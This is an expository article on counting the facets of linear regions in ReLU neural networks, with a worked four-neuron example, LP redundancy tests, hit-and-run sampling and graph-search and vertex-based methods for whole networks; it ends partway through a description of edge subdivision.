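# Counting the facets of a neural network's linear regions, and its use in polytope-based verification

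## Regions, facets and neurons in a ReLU network

A neural network is a function built from layers of small units called neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant (the bias) to get its pre-activation z, and applies a simple nonlinear function to z. In a ReLU network that function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The neuron is on when z is positive and off otherwise. Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2023), in *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*, call ReLU the most commonly used activation function and trace its first use in neural networks to 2010.

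A ReLU network is piecewise linear because ReLU itself has two linear pieces. The input space splits into convex regions with flat walls, and inside each region the network computes a single linear function plus a constant. With two inputs the regions are polygons, some of them unbounded, and with d inputs they are d-dimensional polytopes. A facet is one of these flat walls. It has one dimension fewer than the input space, so it is an edge of a polygon or a face of a three-dimensional solid.

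Facet counting means finding the number of facets, or walls, of each region. In almost every network, this equals the number of neighbouring regions. Verification is the attempt to prove that no input in a given set leads to a bad output. The count matters for verification because some methods move from region to region through the walls and others store sets of inputs as lists of walls.

### One neuron, one inequality

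In a network with d inputs and n hidden neurons, each input vector v switches some neurons on and leaves the rest off. The activation pattern of v records which neurons are on and which are off. A region is the set of all inputs that share one pattern, provided the set has nonzero volume. A short calculation shows that a region's walls are flat, and *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (Xu, Vaughan and colleagues, 2021) carries it out layer by layer.

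The first layer has pre-activations z₁ = W₁v + b₁, where W₁ holds the weights and b₁ the biases. Each of them is a linear function of the input, whatever the pattern. Now fix the pattern. An off neuron outputs zero and an on neuron outputs its pre-activation, so the layer as a whole outputs D₁z₁, where D₁ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every neuron that is on and a 0 for every neuron that is off. The ReLU has gone, and a constant matrix stands in its place. The second layer's pre-activations are then

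z₂ = W₂D₁z₁ + b₂ = (W₂D₁W₁)v + (W₂D₁b₁ + b₂),

which is linear in v again. The third layer repeats the step with D₂, and so on to the last hidden layer. Throughout the region, then, neuron i has a pre-activation of the form aᵢ·v + cᵢ, with a fixed vector aᵢ and a fixed number cᵢ. If the neuron is on, this expression is positive; if it is off, the expression is negative or zero. Either way the neuron contributes exactly one linear inequality, and that inequality keeps v on one side of a flat hyperplane, in what geometers call a half-space.

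An input satisfies all n inequalities exactly when its pattern is the prescribed one. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) prove this by induction on the layers in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*. The argument can look circular, since the coefficients depend on the pattern and the pattern depends on the input. But the first layer's inequalities have the same coefficients under every pattern, so an input that satisfies them puts the first layer in the prescribed state. The second layer's formulas are then correct for that input, and the same reasoning applies to each later layer.

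A region is therefore an intersection of n half-spaces, which makes it convex. In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) prove that regions are convex for every piecewise linear activation function. A region also has at most n facets, because each inequality contributes at most one.

Many of the inequalities that define a region do not produce a facet. An inequality is redundant if dropping it leaves the region unchanged, because the others already imply it. Grigsby and Lindsey (2020), in *On transversality of bent hyperplane arrangements and the topological expressiveness*, quote the standard result from polyhedral geometry that, once the redundant inequalities are removed, the remaining ones match the facets one to one. Redundant inequalities can be found by solving linear programs (LPs), which maximise a linear function under linear inequalities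 and which computers solve efficiently.

Some of a region's inequalities are usually redundant. Xu and colleagues trained a network with two inputs and one hidden layer of 20 neurons, whose lines cut a square of inputs into 91 regions. The region they single out has 4 neighbours, so 16 of its 20 inequalities are redundant. *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (2020) reports that the raw list of inequalities for an arbitrary pattern often contains redundant ones.

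### A network with four neurons

A network with two inputs, x and y, is small enough to work through by hand. Let the first layer have three neurons, with pre-activations

x,  y  and  x + y − 1,

and let the second layer have one neuron, with pre-activation

ReLU(x) + ReLU(y) − 1/2.

The network's output is a multiple of this last neuron's output plus a constant. No ReLU follows it, so it adds no walls.

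The fold of a neuron is the set of inputs where its pre-activation is zero. First-layer folds are hyperplanes, in this case the lines x = 0, y = 0 and x + y = 1. No two are parallel and they do not all meet at one point, so they cut the plane into 7 regions, which Huchette and colleagues give as the maximum for three lines. Each line is cut into three pieces by the other two, so there are 9 facets. Three neurons have 2³ = 8 conceivable on/off patterns, but the pattern with the first two neurons off and the third on never occurs.

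The region x < 0, y < 0 shows why. The third neuron is off there, which contributes the inequality x + y < 1. This inequality is redundant because two negative numbers always add up to less than 1. The LP test maximises x + y subject to x ≤ 0 and y ≤ 0. The maximum is 0, which is less than 1, so the line x + y = 1 does not touch the region. The region is therefore a quarter-plane with 2 facets.

The second-layer neuron has a different formula in each quarter of the plane:

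- where x and y are both positive, its pre-activation is x + y − 1/2;
- where only x is positive, it is x − 1/2;
- where only y is positive, it is y − 1/2;
- where both are negative, it is −1/2 everywhere.

Its fold therefore comes in from the left along y = 1/2, turns at (0, 1/2), follows x + y = 1/2 to (1/2, 0), then turns again and runs down along x = 1/2. Hanin and Rolnick call such sets "bent hyperplanes". They show that, for almost all weights, the fold of a later neuron coincides with a single hyperplane inside each region of the earlier layers and can bend only where it meets an earlier neuron's fold. The neuron has no fold where both inputs are negative, but it still contributes its one inequality there, −1/2 < 0, which contains no variable and is always true. Vincent and Schwager (2022) call such cases degenerate constraints and allow for them in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*.

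The fold cuts the central triangle, the region below it and the region to its left each in two, which raises the number of regions from seven to 10. It adds three facets of its own and splits two existing facets at the points where it bends, so the number of facets rises to 9 + 3 + 2 = 14. In the table, the pattern lists the four neurons in order, with 1 for on and 0 for off.

| Pattern | Region | Facets | Redundant inequalities |
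|---|---|---|---|
| 1111 | x > 0, y > 0, x + y > 1 | 3 | x + y > 1/2 |
| 1101 | x > 0, y > 0, 1/2 < x + y < 1 | 4 | none |
| 1100 | x > 0, y > 0, x + y < 1/2 | 3 | x + y < 1 |
| 1011 | y < 0, x + y > 1 | 2 | x > 0; x > 1/2 |
| 1001 | x > 1/2, y < 0, x + y < 1 | 3 | x > 0 |
| 1000 | 0 < x < 1/2, y < 0 | 3 | x + y < 1 |
| 0111 | x < 0, x + y > 1 | 2 | y > 0; y > 1/2 |
| 0101 | x < 0, y > 1/2, x + y < 1 | 3 | y > 0 |
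| 0100 | x < 0, 0 < y < 1/2 | 3 | x + y < 1 |
| 0000 | x < 0, y < 0 | 2 | x + y < 1; −1/2 < 0 |

One region has 4 facets, six have 3 and three have 2. These counts add up to 28, twice the number of facets, because every facet belongs to two regions. The mean is 28/10 = 2.8 facets per region, which is below twice the input dimension, an upper bound on the mean in almost every network. The quadrilateral 1101 is the only region where all four inequalities define facets.

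### Crossing a facet

For almost all weight settings, when an input leaves a region through the interior of a facet on neuron i's hyperplane, only neuron i's pre-activation changes sign. The pre-activation of any other neuron j is linear on the region and does not change sign there, so in the facet's interior it is either zero everywhere or zero nowhere. If it were zero everywhere, neurons i and j would have the same hyperplane, which these weight settings rule out. Neuron j's pre-activation is therefore nonzero at the crossing, and by continuity it keeps its sign just beyond. Neuron i's pre-activation does change sign, because the layers before it keep their pattern, so it is the same linear function on both sides of the facet, and that function passes through zero.

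Crossing a facet flips exactly one neuron, and the new pattern belongs to exactly one region. A region therefore has a different neighbour across each facet. Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, build their analysis on the neighbour graph, which has one node per region and one edge per shared facet. A region's facet count is the number of edges at its node. The four-neuron network's graph has 10 nodes and 14 edges.

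Flipping one neuron can still change several inequalities. Crossing the line y = 0 downward from region 1101 switches off the second neuron, which changes the second-layer inequality from x + y > 1/2 to x > 1/2. The fourth neuron stays on. The two inequalities agree on the line because y is zero there.

Flipping one entry of a region's activation pattern does not always give the pattern of a neighbouring region, although *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) says it does. Flipping the third neuron of region 0000 gives 0010, which no input produces, and the same happens with every redundant inequality in the table. *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (Sattelberg, Cavalieri et al., 2020) gives an example with only two neurons, whose pre-activations are x + y + 1 and x + y, so the second can never be on while the first is off.

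*Discrete Functional Geometry of ReLU Networks via ReLU Transition Graphs* (2025) treats sharing a facet and differing in exactly one neuron as equivalent. This holds with one hidden layer but can fail with two, even when both patterns occur. In one counterexample, the network has a single input x, the first layer has pre-activations x and x + 2, and a second-layer neuron has pre-activation 2ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 2) + 1, which equals |x| − 1 for x above −2. The interval from −2 to −1 and the half-line beyond 1 then have patterns that differ only in the first neuron, but they share no facet because the interval from −1 to 1 lies between them.

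*Algorithmic Determination of the Combinatorial Structure of the Linear Regions* (Masden, 2022) proves that two networks can have the same set of activation patterns while their regions fit together differently. Masden therefore records the sign of each neuron's pre-activation as plus, minus or 0. A facet's sequence has exactly one 0, and replacing it with a plus or a minus gives the sequences of the two regions on either side. Two regions whose patterns differ in one place are neighbours only if the sequence with a 0 in that place also occurs.

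All these statements are about generic networks, which have no coincidences such as two neurons sharing a fold and therefore flipping together. Grigsby and Lindsey prove that almost all weight settings satisfy their two conditions, one for the folds within a layer and one for the folds of different layers. Changing the constant −1/2 to 0 in the four-neuron network breaks the second condition, because the last neuron's pre-activation is then zero on the entire quarter-plane x ≤ 0, y ≤ 0, and its fold has an area. The original network meets both conditions, even though the diagonal piece of the last neuron's fold is parallel to x + y = 1. Gaines and Bi's informal description of genericity also rules out parallel pieces. Raising one of the two second-layer weights from 1 to 1.01 makes the pieces no longer parallel without changing any count in the table.

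### Differences in vocabulary

Papers on this subject use "face" and "facet" in conflicting ways. In polyhedral geometry a face can have any dimension. The corners, edges and squares of a cube are all faces, but only the squares are facets. Gaines and Bi use "face" to mean "facet" and say so, as do Fan, Huang and colleagues (2023) in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Simple Polytopes*. Masden does the reverse, using "facet" for faces "of all dimensions". Sattelberg and colleagues use "facet" for the regions themselves, so when they mention growth in the number of facets, they mean the number of regions.

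Other terms vary without causing much confusion. Regions are also called cells, polytopes or activation regions. *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* calls a non-redundant inequality an "essential constraint", while Xu and colleagues call it a "boundary". The neighbour graph is also called the connectivity graph, the polytope graph or the ReLU transition graph.

Some differences do change the numbers. Xu and colleagues call two regions of a deep network adjacent only if they lie inside the same region of the preceding layers. Under that definition the four-neuron network has 3 adjacent pairs instead of 14, since only the walls on the last neuron's fold count. Fan and colleagues restrict the input space to a large cube, which makes every region bounded. A bounded region has at least d + 1 facets, so the three regions with 2 facets in the table, which are all unbounded, would gain facets.

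The word "region" is the least settled of these terms. Stargalla and colleagues found six non-equivalent definitions in the literature, and one small network in their paper has 7, 5, 4 or 3 regions depending on the definition. They call a full-dimensional set with a single activation pattern a proper activation region. Several of the other definitions depend only on the function the network computes, so they count linear pieces, each of which may combine several activation regions. In the four-neuron network, for instance, the third neuron has weight zero in the second layer, so its fold separates regions on which the output follows the same formula.

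### From counting regions to describing them

For years, researchers mainly asked how many of these regions a network has. They used the count to measure how complicated a function the network can express, and it seemed to explain the advantage of deep networks. Huchette and colleagues give the example of a layer of four neurons that turns the interval from 0 to 1 into a zigzag with four straight segments. Stacking L such layers repeats the zigzag inside each segment and produces 4ᴸ regions, so the count grows exponentially with depth.

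Hanin and Rolnick showed that networks typically have far fewer regions than they could. For networks with random weights, under mild assumptions, they bounded the average number of regions per unit of volume by (Tn)ᵈ/d!, where T is a constant that depends on the typical size of the gradients and the spread of the biases. The formula has no separate factor for depth. In their experiments on images of handwritten digits, the number of regions in a two-dimensional slice started near n²/2, dipped slightly during training and then recovered, but did not grow exponentially.

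Fan and colleagues argue that a function with few regions is not necessarily simple, because each region could still have an extremely complicated shape. A region can have anywhere from a handful of facets to n, and a count of regions does not measure this. Gaines and Bi add that the number of regions also leaves out how they are arranged, even though a network is nonlinear only at the boundaries between regions.

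Nine neurons with parallel folds cut the plane into 10 regions, as the four-neuron network does, but these regions are strips with at most 2 facets each. The mean is 18/10 = 1.8 facets per region, compared with 2.8 for the four-neuron network.

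## Counting the facets of a single region

An exact facet count starts from any input inside the region. One forward pass gives the activation pattern, which fixes the n inequalities. An LP then tests each inequality for redundancy, and the facet count is the number that are not redundant.

In the four-neuron network, the input (0.2, 0.1) produces the pre-activations 0.2, 0.1, −0.7 and −0.2, so its pattern is 1100. With all the inequalities turned the same way round, the region is the set where

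−x ≤ 0,  −y ≤ 0,  x + y ≤ 1  and  x + y ≤ 1/2.

This is a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1/2, 0) and (0, 1/2). LPs use ≤ instead of <, which adds the walls to the region but does not change the number of walls.

### The redundancy test

Let s·v ≤ t be the inequality to test. Fukuda (2004), in *Is there any efficient algorithm to remove redundant inequalities*, gives this LP:

maximise s·v, subject to the other n − 1 inequalities and s·v ≤ t + 1.

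The inequality is redundant if and only if the maximum is at most t. If it is redundant, the other inequalities imply s·v ≤ t, so the maximum cannot exceed t. Conversely, if it is not redundant, some point p satisfies all the others but has s·p > t. Every point on the line segment from the input to p also satisfies the others, and s·v rises continuously along the segment from below t to above it. Just after s·v passes t, it is still below t + 1, so those points are feasible for the LP and its maximum exceeds t.

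In the third neuron's test, its inequality x + y ≤ 1 becomes x + y ≤ 2. The maximum of x + y is then 1/2, because the fourth neuron's inequality still applies. This is less than 1, so the third neuron's inequality is redundant. In the fourth neuron's test, x + y ≤ 1/2 becomes x + y ≤ 3/2. The maximum is then 1, the limit set by the third neuron's inequality. This is more than 1/2, so the fourth neuron contributes a facet.

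Deleting the tested inequality instead of relaxing it would give the same answers here, and *Redundancies in Linear Systems with two Variables per Inequality* (Fukuda and Szedlák, 2016) uses that version of the test. But without −x ≤ 0, x can decrease without limit, so the LP for that inequality has no maximum. Relaxing the inequality to −x ≤ 1 gives a maximum of 1, which is above 0, so x = 0 is a facet. Any positive relaxation would work. Inequalities without variables need no special treatment. For −1/2 < 0 in region 0000, the objective is 0 everywhere and the bound is 1/2, so the inequality is redundant.

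Gaines and Bi use Fukuda's test on ReLU networks. The LP printed in their appendix has a sign error, since it maximises −s·v and so moves away from the wall. Fukuda's version has the right sign.

### The cost of an exact count

An exact count takes n LPs, each with d variables and n inequalities. LPs have polynomial-time algorithms, so the count takes polynomial time. In 2016 the known polynomial bounds on the number of arithmetic steps for general LPs still depended on how many digits the coefficients had. Fukuda and Szedlák could remove that dependence only for systems with at most two variables per inequality, a condition that a neuron connected to three or more inputs normally breaks. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-found algorithm that removes the dependence for all LPs, as Huiberts describes in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*. The number of arithmetic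 steps in a facet count is therefore bounded by a polynomial in n and d alone.

Removing redundant inequalities is fundamentally no easier than linear programming. *Canonical representations of polyhedra* proves that the two problems are polynomially equivalent, so a fast method for either one gives a fast method for the other.

The LPs can be much smaller, though. Fukuda and Szedlák describe a method due to Clarkson that still solves n LPs, but each has at most about s inequalities instead of n, where s is the number of facets. The method starts with an empty list of facets and tests each inequality against only the facets found so far. If the listed inequalities imply the tested one, it is redundant. Otherwise the LP returns a point that satisfies the whole list but violates the tested inequality. That point lies outside the region, so the straight line from the input to the point leaves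 the region, and the first hyperplane it crosses defines a facet. This facet is new, because no listed hyperplane separates the input from the point. Each LP therefore either eliminates an inequality or adds a facet to the list.

Suppose the method begins on region 1100 with x + y ≤ 1. The list is empty, so the relaxed LP has maximum 2 and might return the point (1, 1). The line from (0.2, 0.1) to (1, 1) meets x + y = 1/2 first, so the fourth neuron goes on the list. A second LP tests x + y ≤ 1 against x + y ≤ 1/2 alone and shows that x + y ≤ 1 is redundant. Two more LPs identify the walls x = 0 and y = 0, bringing the total to four LPs.

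Clarkson's method needs an interior point to start from. Finding one takes extra work for a general system of inequalities, but here the input is already one.

### Rounding errors

Solvers work with rounded numbers, so in practice the test is whether the maximum exceeds t by more than a small tolerance. Suppose a fifth neuron added the inequality x ≤ 1/2 − δ to region 1100, with δ small and positive. It would cut off the corner at (1/2, 0) and create a wall of length δ. The LP's maximum would be 1/2, which exceeds the bound by δ. If δ is 10⁻⁸ and the tolerance is 10⁻⁶, the count misses a real facet. With a tolerance of zero, a rounding error can cause a redundant inequality that passes just outside a corner to be counted as a facet.

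Gaines and Bi say they relax the inequality for numerical precision. The relaxation lets the maximum exceed t by a clear margin at most facets, but it cannot help at a tiny facet like this one, where the neighbouring walls keep the maximum close to t.

Scaling also matters, because dividing an inequality by 1,000 leaves the region unchanged but can shrink the excess a thousandfold. The coefficients of deep neurons are sums of products of weights from several layers, so their sizes can vary widely. Dividing each inequality by the length of its coefficient vector turns the excess into a distance, so a single tolerance represents the same distance for every neuron.

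A forward pass can check a doubtful facet. The segment from the input to the LP's solution crosses the wall in the facet's interior, and a forward pass just beyond the crossing should show that exactly one neuron has flipped. In the fourth neuron's test, for example, the solution might be (1, 0). The segment then crosses x + y = 1/2 at (3/7, 1/14), and the activation pattern just past that point is 1101.

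### Counting with random lines

For large networks, even a polynomial number of LPs can be too many. Fan and colleagues wanted to count the facets of 200 regions in a version of LeNet-5, a small image classifier, with 26,796 inequalities per region. Exact counts would have taken more than five million LPs, so they used a random method called hit-and-run.

Berbee, Boender and colleagues (1987), in *Hit-and-Run Algorithms for the Identification of Nonredundant Linear Inequalities*, analyse the method and test it. Write the i-th inequality as aᵢ·v ≤ bᵢ. From a point X inside the region, choose a random direction u and follow the line X + λu both ways. It meets the i-th hyperplane at

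λᵢ = (bᵢ − aᵢ·X)/(aᵢ·u).

The smallest positive λᵢ and the negative λᵢ closest to zero identify the first wall in each direction. The algorithm records both walls, chooses the next X at random on the segment between them, and repeats. Each line takes about n·d multiplications, or only about n if u always runs along a coordinate axis.

The first wall a line hits in each direction is a facet. A point just beyond it violates that wall's inequality and no other, so the inequality cannot be redundant. The exception is a line that passes exactly through a point where two walls meet, which has probability zero. From (0.2, 0.1), a horizontal line meets x + y = 1/2 after 0.2 to the right and x = 0 after 0.2 to the left, so it gives two facets. A vertical line through the same point adds a third, y = 0.

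The sampler never hits x + y = 1 first, however many lines it draws. But a facet it has not yet hit would also be missing from its output, so a missing constraint may still be a facet. The number of facets found is therefore only a lower bound on the total.

A facet's chance of being hit depends on how large it looks from inside the region. Seen from (0.2, 0.1), the walls y = 0 and x + y = 1/2 each span 135° and x = 0 spans 90°, so a random ray hits them with probabilities 3/8, 3/8 and 1/4. If we add the fifth neuron with δ = 0.001, about one ray in 2,100 hits its wall, whereas a single LP finds it. If X never moves, the method is called Stand-and-Hit, and *Probabilistic algorithms for extreme point identification* (2007) uses the hit frequencies, in a dual form of the problem, to estimate such angles. Moving X averages the chances over the region, which helps find walls that are hard to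 see from the starting point but not walls that look small from everywhere in the region.

In more dimensions, the chances of hitting each facet become very unequal. For systems of fewer than 100 inequalities in 20 dimensions, Berbee and colleagues frequently saw facets with a hit rate below one in 10,000.

They therefore designed a stopping rule that estimates the number of undiscovered facets from the number of hits and the number of distinct walls so far, and stops when the estimate rounds to zero. On six test problems with known answers, it often stopped too early:

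| Inequalities | Dimension | Facets | Found with random directions | Found with coordinate directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 91 | 26 | 52 | 51 | 48 |
| 29 | 5 | 11 | 7 | 11 |
| 59 | 23 | 54 | 49 | 54 |
| 20 | 10 | 19 | 11 | 18 |
| 20 | 10 | 18 | 11 | 15 |
| 30 | 10 | 18 | 11 | 15 |

Random directions missed at least one facet in all six problems, and coordinate directions missed some in four. The worst shortfalls came in the last two problems, where the random-direction runs stopped after only 300 hits.

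Fan and colleagues use a simpler rule and wait longer, stopping after 1,000 consecutive iterations without a new facet. This limits how often a line would hit an undiscovered facet, but not how many undiscovered facets there are. Suppose 1,000 facets are undiscovered and each has a hit probability of one in 10 million, so together they account for one hit in 10,000. Even if every iteration records both ends of its line, the chance of finding none of them in 1,000 iterations is about 82%.

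Berbee and colleagues present hit-and-run as a preprocessor, and it suits that role better than counting. The facets it finds need no further test, so LPs are necessary only for the inequalities whose boundary was never the first one a line hit. Running those LPs turns the lower bound on the number of facets into an exact count.

### Walls that belong to no neuron

Hit-and-run needs a bounded region, because in an unbounded one some lines never meet the boundary in one direction, which leaves no finite segment on which to choose the next point. Fan and colleagues restrict the inputs to a cube, with every coordinate between −B and B, which makes every region bounded. The cube also adds 2d hyperplanes, and a region that reaches the cube's boundary gains facets there. These facets do not come from any neuron and have no neighbouring region on the other side.

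The effect can be large. If the four-neuron network's inputs are restricted to a square with B = 2, all 10 regions remain, and eight of them touch the edge of the square. Region 0000 goes from 2 facets to 4, and region 1001 goes from 3 to 5. The total rises from 28 to 40, and the mean from 2.8 to 4.

With three inputs, the box can raise the mean number of facets per region above 2d, the upper limit for generic networks on the whole input space. This happens with a single neuron whose plane passes through the centre of the cube at right angles to a long diagonal. The plane meets all six faces of the cube, so each half is bounded by part of every face and by the cut. Both regions therefore have 7 facets, compared with 1 each without the box, and the mean of 7 exceeds 2d = 6.

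For images of 28 by 28 pixels, d is 784 and the box has 1,568 walls, enough to badly inflate a count of neighbours. To avoid this, every LP keeps the box's inequalities as constraints but tests only the neurons' inequalities, and hit-and-run does not count hits on the box. In the example, this brings the total back to 28. It does not fix the separate error caused by a box that is too small, which cuts off real walls. With B = 0.3, x + y never reaches 1, so the third neuron's fold is missed.

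### Facets and corners

A polytope's corners, or vertices, describe it as fully as its facets do, but the two counts can be very different. A d-dimensional cube has 2d facets and 2ᵈ corners. In 10 dimensions that is 20 facets and 1,024 corners, and in 784 dimensions it is 1,568 facets and about 10²³⁶ corners. The cube's dual, the cross polytope, has 2d corners and 2ᵈ facets. A region can have that shape only if the network has at least 2ᵈ neurons, since each neuron contributes at most one facet to it. A region can, however, have more corners than the network has neurons. Figures in *Frequently Asked Questions in Polyhedral Computation* (Fukuda, 2022) imply that a five-dimensional polytope with 30 facets can have up to 702 corners.

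Counting corners is also much harder than counting facets. Dyer and Linial independently proved that counting a polytope's corners from its inequalities is #P-complete, a result listed in *Number of Vertices*. The problem is therefore as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula, and a polynomial-time algorithm for it would prove that P equals NP. Counting the corners of a ReLU network's region is just as hard, because every full-dimensional polytope is a region of some network with one hidden layer. If neuron i has the pre-activation bᵢ − aᵢ·v, the polytope is the region where every neuron is on.

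The difficulty remains in generic networks. In a generic network, exactly d facets meet at each corner of a region, so a bounded region is a simple polytope. Dyer proved that even deciding whether a simple polytope has at least k corners is NP-hard. Listing the corners of a simple polytope takes time polynomial in the combined size of the input and output, according to *Vertex Enumeration*, but the output can be exponentially long. If the dimension is fixed, both counting and listing take polynomial time.

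*An Efficient Algorithm for Vertex Enumeration of Arrangement* (Dong, Fan and colleagues, 2024) presents an algorithm that lists every point where d of n hyperplanes in d dimensions meet, with neural networks as one motivation. If the hyperplanes are in general position, there are n!/(d!(n − d)!) such points. For one layer of 100 neurons with 10 inputs, that is about 17 trillion points, whereas counting the facets of any one region exactly takes 100 linear programs.

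Even the shortest path between two corners can be long. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture was that the number of edges on such a path is at most polynomial in the number of facets and the dimension. The other result in OpenAI's November 2026 release disproved this, and Kalai (2026) discusses the disproof in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*. The simplex method, a standard way to solve LPs, moves from corner to corner along edges, so no rule for choosing the edges can guarantee a polynomial number of steps from every starting corner. The method is still fast in practice.

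Checking corners can still save work when most inequalities are redundant. Fukuda suggests picking slightly more than d non-redundant inequalities, listing the corners of the polytope they define, and checking every other inequality at those corners. If the polytope is bounded and an inequality holds at every corner, it is redundant and needs no LP. For region 1100, the corners (0, 0), (1/2, 0) and (0, 1/2) all satisfy the third neuron's inequality, x + y ≤ 1, so three additions are enough to eliminate it.

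## Counting facets across a whole network

A search that starts in one region can reach all the others through their facets. It needs only the LP test for a single region and the fact that crossing a facet flips one neuron. Gaines and Bi use a breadth-first search, which handles regions in the order it finds them:

1. Run any input through the network and put its activation pattern in a queue.
2. Take the pattern at the front of the queue, compute its n inequalities and find the ones that define facets.
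3. For each of these facets, flip the facet's neuron to get the neighbour's pattern, and record an edge between the two patterns.
4. If the neighbour is new, add it to the back of the queue.
5. Return to step 2 until the queue is empty.

Step 2 starts afresh for every region because a flipped neuron changes the inequalities of later layers.

The search reaches every region. Almost every straight segment between any two regions avoids the places where facets meet, because those places have two fewer dimensions than the input space. Such a segment crosses one facet at a time, through the facet's interior, and so traces a path between the two regions in the neighbour graph.

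In the four-neuron network, a search from region 1100 begins like this:

| Region taken from the queue | Neighbours across its facets | New regions | Regions so far | Edges so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 0100, 1000, 1101 | 0100, 1000, 1101 | 4 | 3 |
| 0100 | 1100, 0000, 0101 | 0000, 0101 | 6 | 5 |
| 1000 | 0000, 1100, 1001 | 1001 | 7 | 7 |
| 1101 | 0101, 1001, 1111, 1100 | 1111 | 8 | 10 |

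Region 0000 comes next and adds no new regions or edges. Regions 0101 and 1001 lead to the last two regions, 0111 and 1011, and region 1111 supplies the last two edges. The search ends with 10 regions and 14 edges after 40 LPs, four per region. Fourteen of those LPs test a wall that the search has already found from the other side, so a program that stores the edges it finds needs only 26.

In any network, the facet counts of all the regions add up to twice the number of shared facets, so the mean number of facets per region depends only on the number of regions and the number of shared facets. Each piece of a bounding box's boundary counts only once. For the square from −2 to 2, with 14 shared facets and 12 boundary pieces, the sum is 2 × 14 + 12 = 40.

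### How far the search gets

Gaines and Bi ran the search on small networks that they had trained to separate three clusters of points. With 16 neurons in each hidden layer, the average numbers of regions were:

| Hidden layers | 2 inputs | 3 inputs | 4 inputs | 5 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 137 | 697 | 2,517 | 6,885 |
| 2 | 541 | 5,628 | 42,243 | 269,000 |
| 3 | 1,141 | 20,000 | 223,000 | 1.78 million |
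| 4 | 2,128 | 54,900 | 624,000 | 5.03 million |

The largest of these networks has only 64 neurons and five inputs. Testing 64 inequalities in each of 5.03 million regions means solving about 322 million LPs. Gaines and Bi spread the work across 32 processors and report times of up to twelve hours for their largest networks. If this one took the full twelve hours, the processors together solved about 7,500 LPs a second.

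The first row offers a check on the search, because the regions of a generic network with one hidden layer of n neurons follow a formula:

1 + n + C(n, 2) + … + C(n, d),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k neurons out of n. For 16 neurons and five inputs this gives exactly 6,885. The average that Gaines and Bi report is 6,884.87, so at least one of their searches missed a region. The likeliest cause is rounding. A region escapes the search only if the solver overlooks every one of its facets from outside, which can happen when the region is tiny.

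A full search was impractical on real data. Gaines and Bi trained a network with one layer of 128 neurons to predict Californian house prices from eight features, and stopped the search after 8 million regions. According to the formula, a generic network of this size has about 1.53 trillion regions, so the search visited roughly one in 190,000. At 7,500 LPs a second, a full search would take more than 800 years.

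For image classifiers, they treated the early layers as a fixed feature extractor and searched only the later layers, with the extracted features as inputs. This reduced a handwritten-digit classifier to five inputs and three layers of 8 neurons, which was small enough to search completely. For a colour-photograph classifier, reduced to ten inputs and two layers of 64 neurons, they again stopped at 8 million regions.

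A breadth-first search that stops early has covered only the regions the fewest crossings away from its starting point. These regions are not a random sample, so averages over them may differ from averages over the whole network.

With one hidden layer, the mean does not require a search at all. The number of shared facets in a generic network is

n + 2C(n, 2) + … + dC(n, d),

which gives 9 for the three first-layer lines of the running example. For the house-price network, the two formulas together give a mean of 15.86 facets per region. They do not give the facet count of any particular region, or how the counts spread around the mean, and neither formula holds for deeper networks.

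### Building regions from their corners

Masden's method works in the opposite direction, from vertices up to regions, and solves no LPs. It uses sign sequences whose entries are plus, minus or 0. In a generic network, d folds meet at each vertex, so the vertex's sequence has exactly d zeros.

Solving every set of d hyperplane equations gives the first layer's vertices. In the running example, these are (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). A forward pass at each point determines the remaining signs.

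For each later layer, the algorithm goes through the regions formed by the layers before it. Within a region, every new fold is a hyperplane, and the algorithm intersects the new folds with each other and with the region's existing faces. It keeps an intersection point only if the signs of the earlier neurons at that point agree with the region's signs.

In the region where x > 0, y < 0 and x + y < 1, the fourth neuron's fold is x = 1/2. It meets the wall y = 0 at (1/2, 0), which is a vertex. It also meets the line x + y = 1 at (1/2, 1/2), but the algorithm discards that point because y is positive there. Across all regions, the second layer adds two vertices, (0, 1/2) and (1/2, 0).

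The sign sequences of the five vertices are enough to count the facets. The point (1/2, 0), for example, has the sign sequence +, 0, −, 0. Replacing both zeros with signs in every way gives the four regions around the point: 1101, 1100, 1001 and 1000. Replacing only one zero gives the four facets that meet there. Doing this at all five vertices and removing duplicates gives the same 10 regions and 14 facets as the search.

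This works only if every region has a vertex. Gaines and Bi quote a result that guarantees this when the first layer has at least d neurons. With fewer neurons, the network's output does not change along some directions in input space, and no region has a vertex. Restricting the inputs to the directions that affect the output solves the problem without changing any facet count.

Rounding causes less trouble than in the LP test. The algorithm computes each vertex by intersecting known folds, so it never needs to test whether a computed number is exactly zero. The other signs at a vertex are correct as long as the numerical errors are small compared with the regions.

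For one layer of 16 neurons and five inputs, Masden's method solves 4,368 small systems of equations, while the breadth-first search solves 110,160 LPs. But the number of vertices grows rapidly with the input dimension, and the house-price network has 1.43 trillion. The method's running time is polynomial in the number of neurons but exponential in the input dimension, and Masden concludes that it is feasible only for low-dimensional slices of a realistic network. The paper's experiments use two to four inputs and at most two hidden layers, with up to 15 neurons per layer.

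### Subdividing edges

In the example, Masden's method finds the vertex (1/2, 0) twice, once in the region above the line y = 0 and once in the region below it. This repeated work grows quickly with the input dimension d, because 2ᵈ⁻¹ regions surround each edge of a generic network. With eight inputs, a method that treats regions separately computes each new vertex on an edge 128 times.

Berzins (2023), in *Polyhedral Complex Extraction from ReLU Networks using Edge Subdivision*, avoids this by storing no regions at all. The method keeps a list of vertices, a list of edges and their sign sequences. It begins with the corners and edges of a box and adds the neurons one at a time, in five steps:

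1. Evaluate the network at every vertex.
2. Read off the sign of the new neuron's pre-activation.
3. Find the edges whose two ends have opposite signs.
4. Place a new vertex on each of these edges and split the edge in two.
5. Join the new vertices with new edges along the fold.

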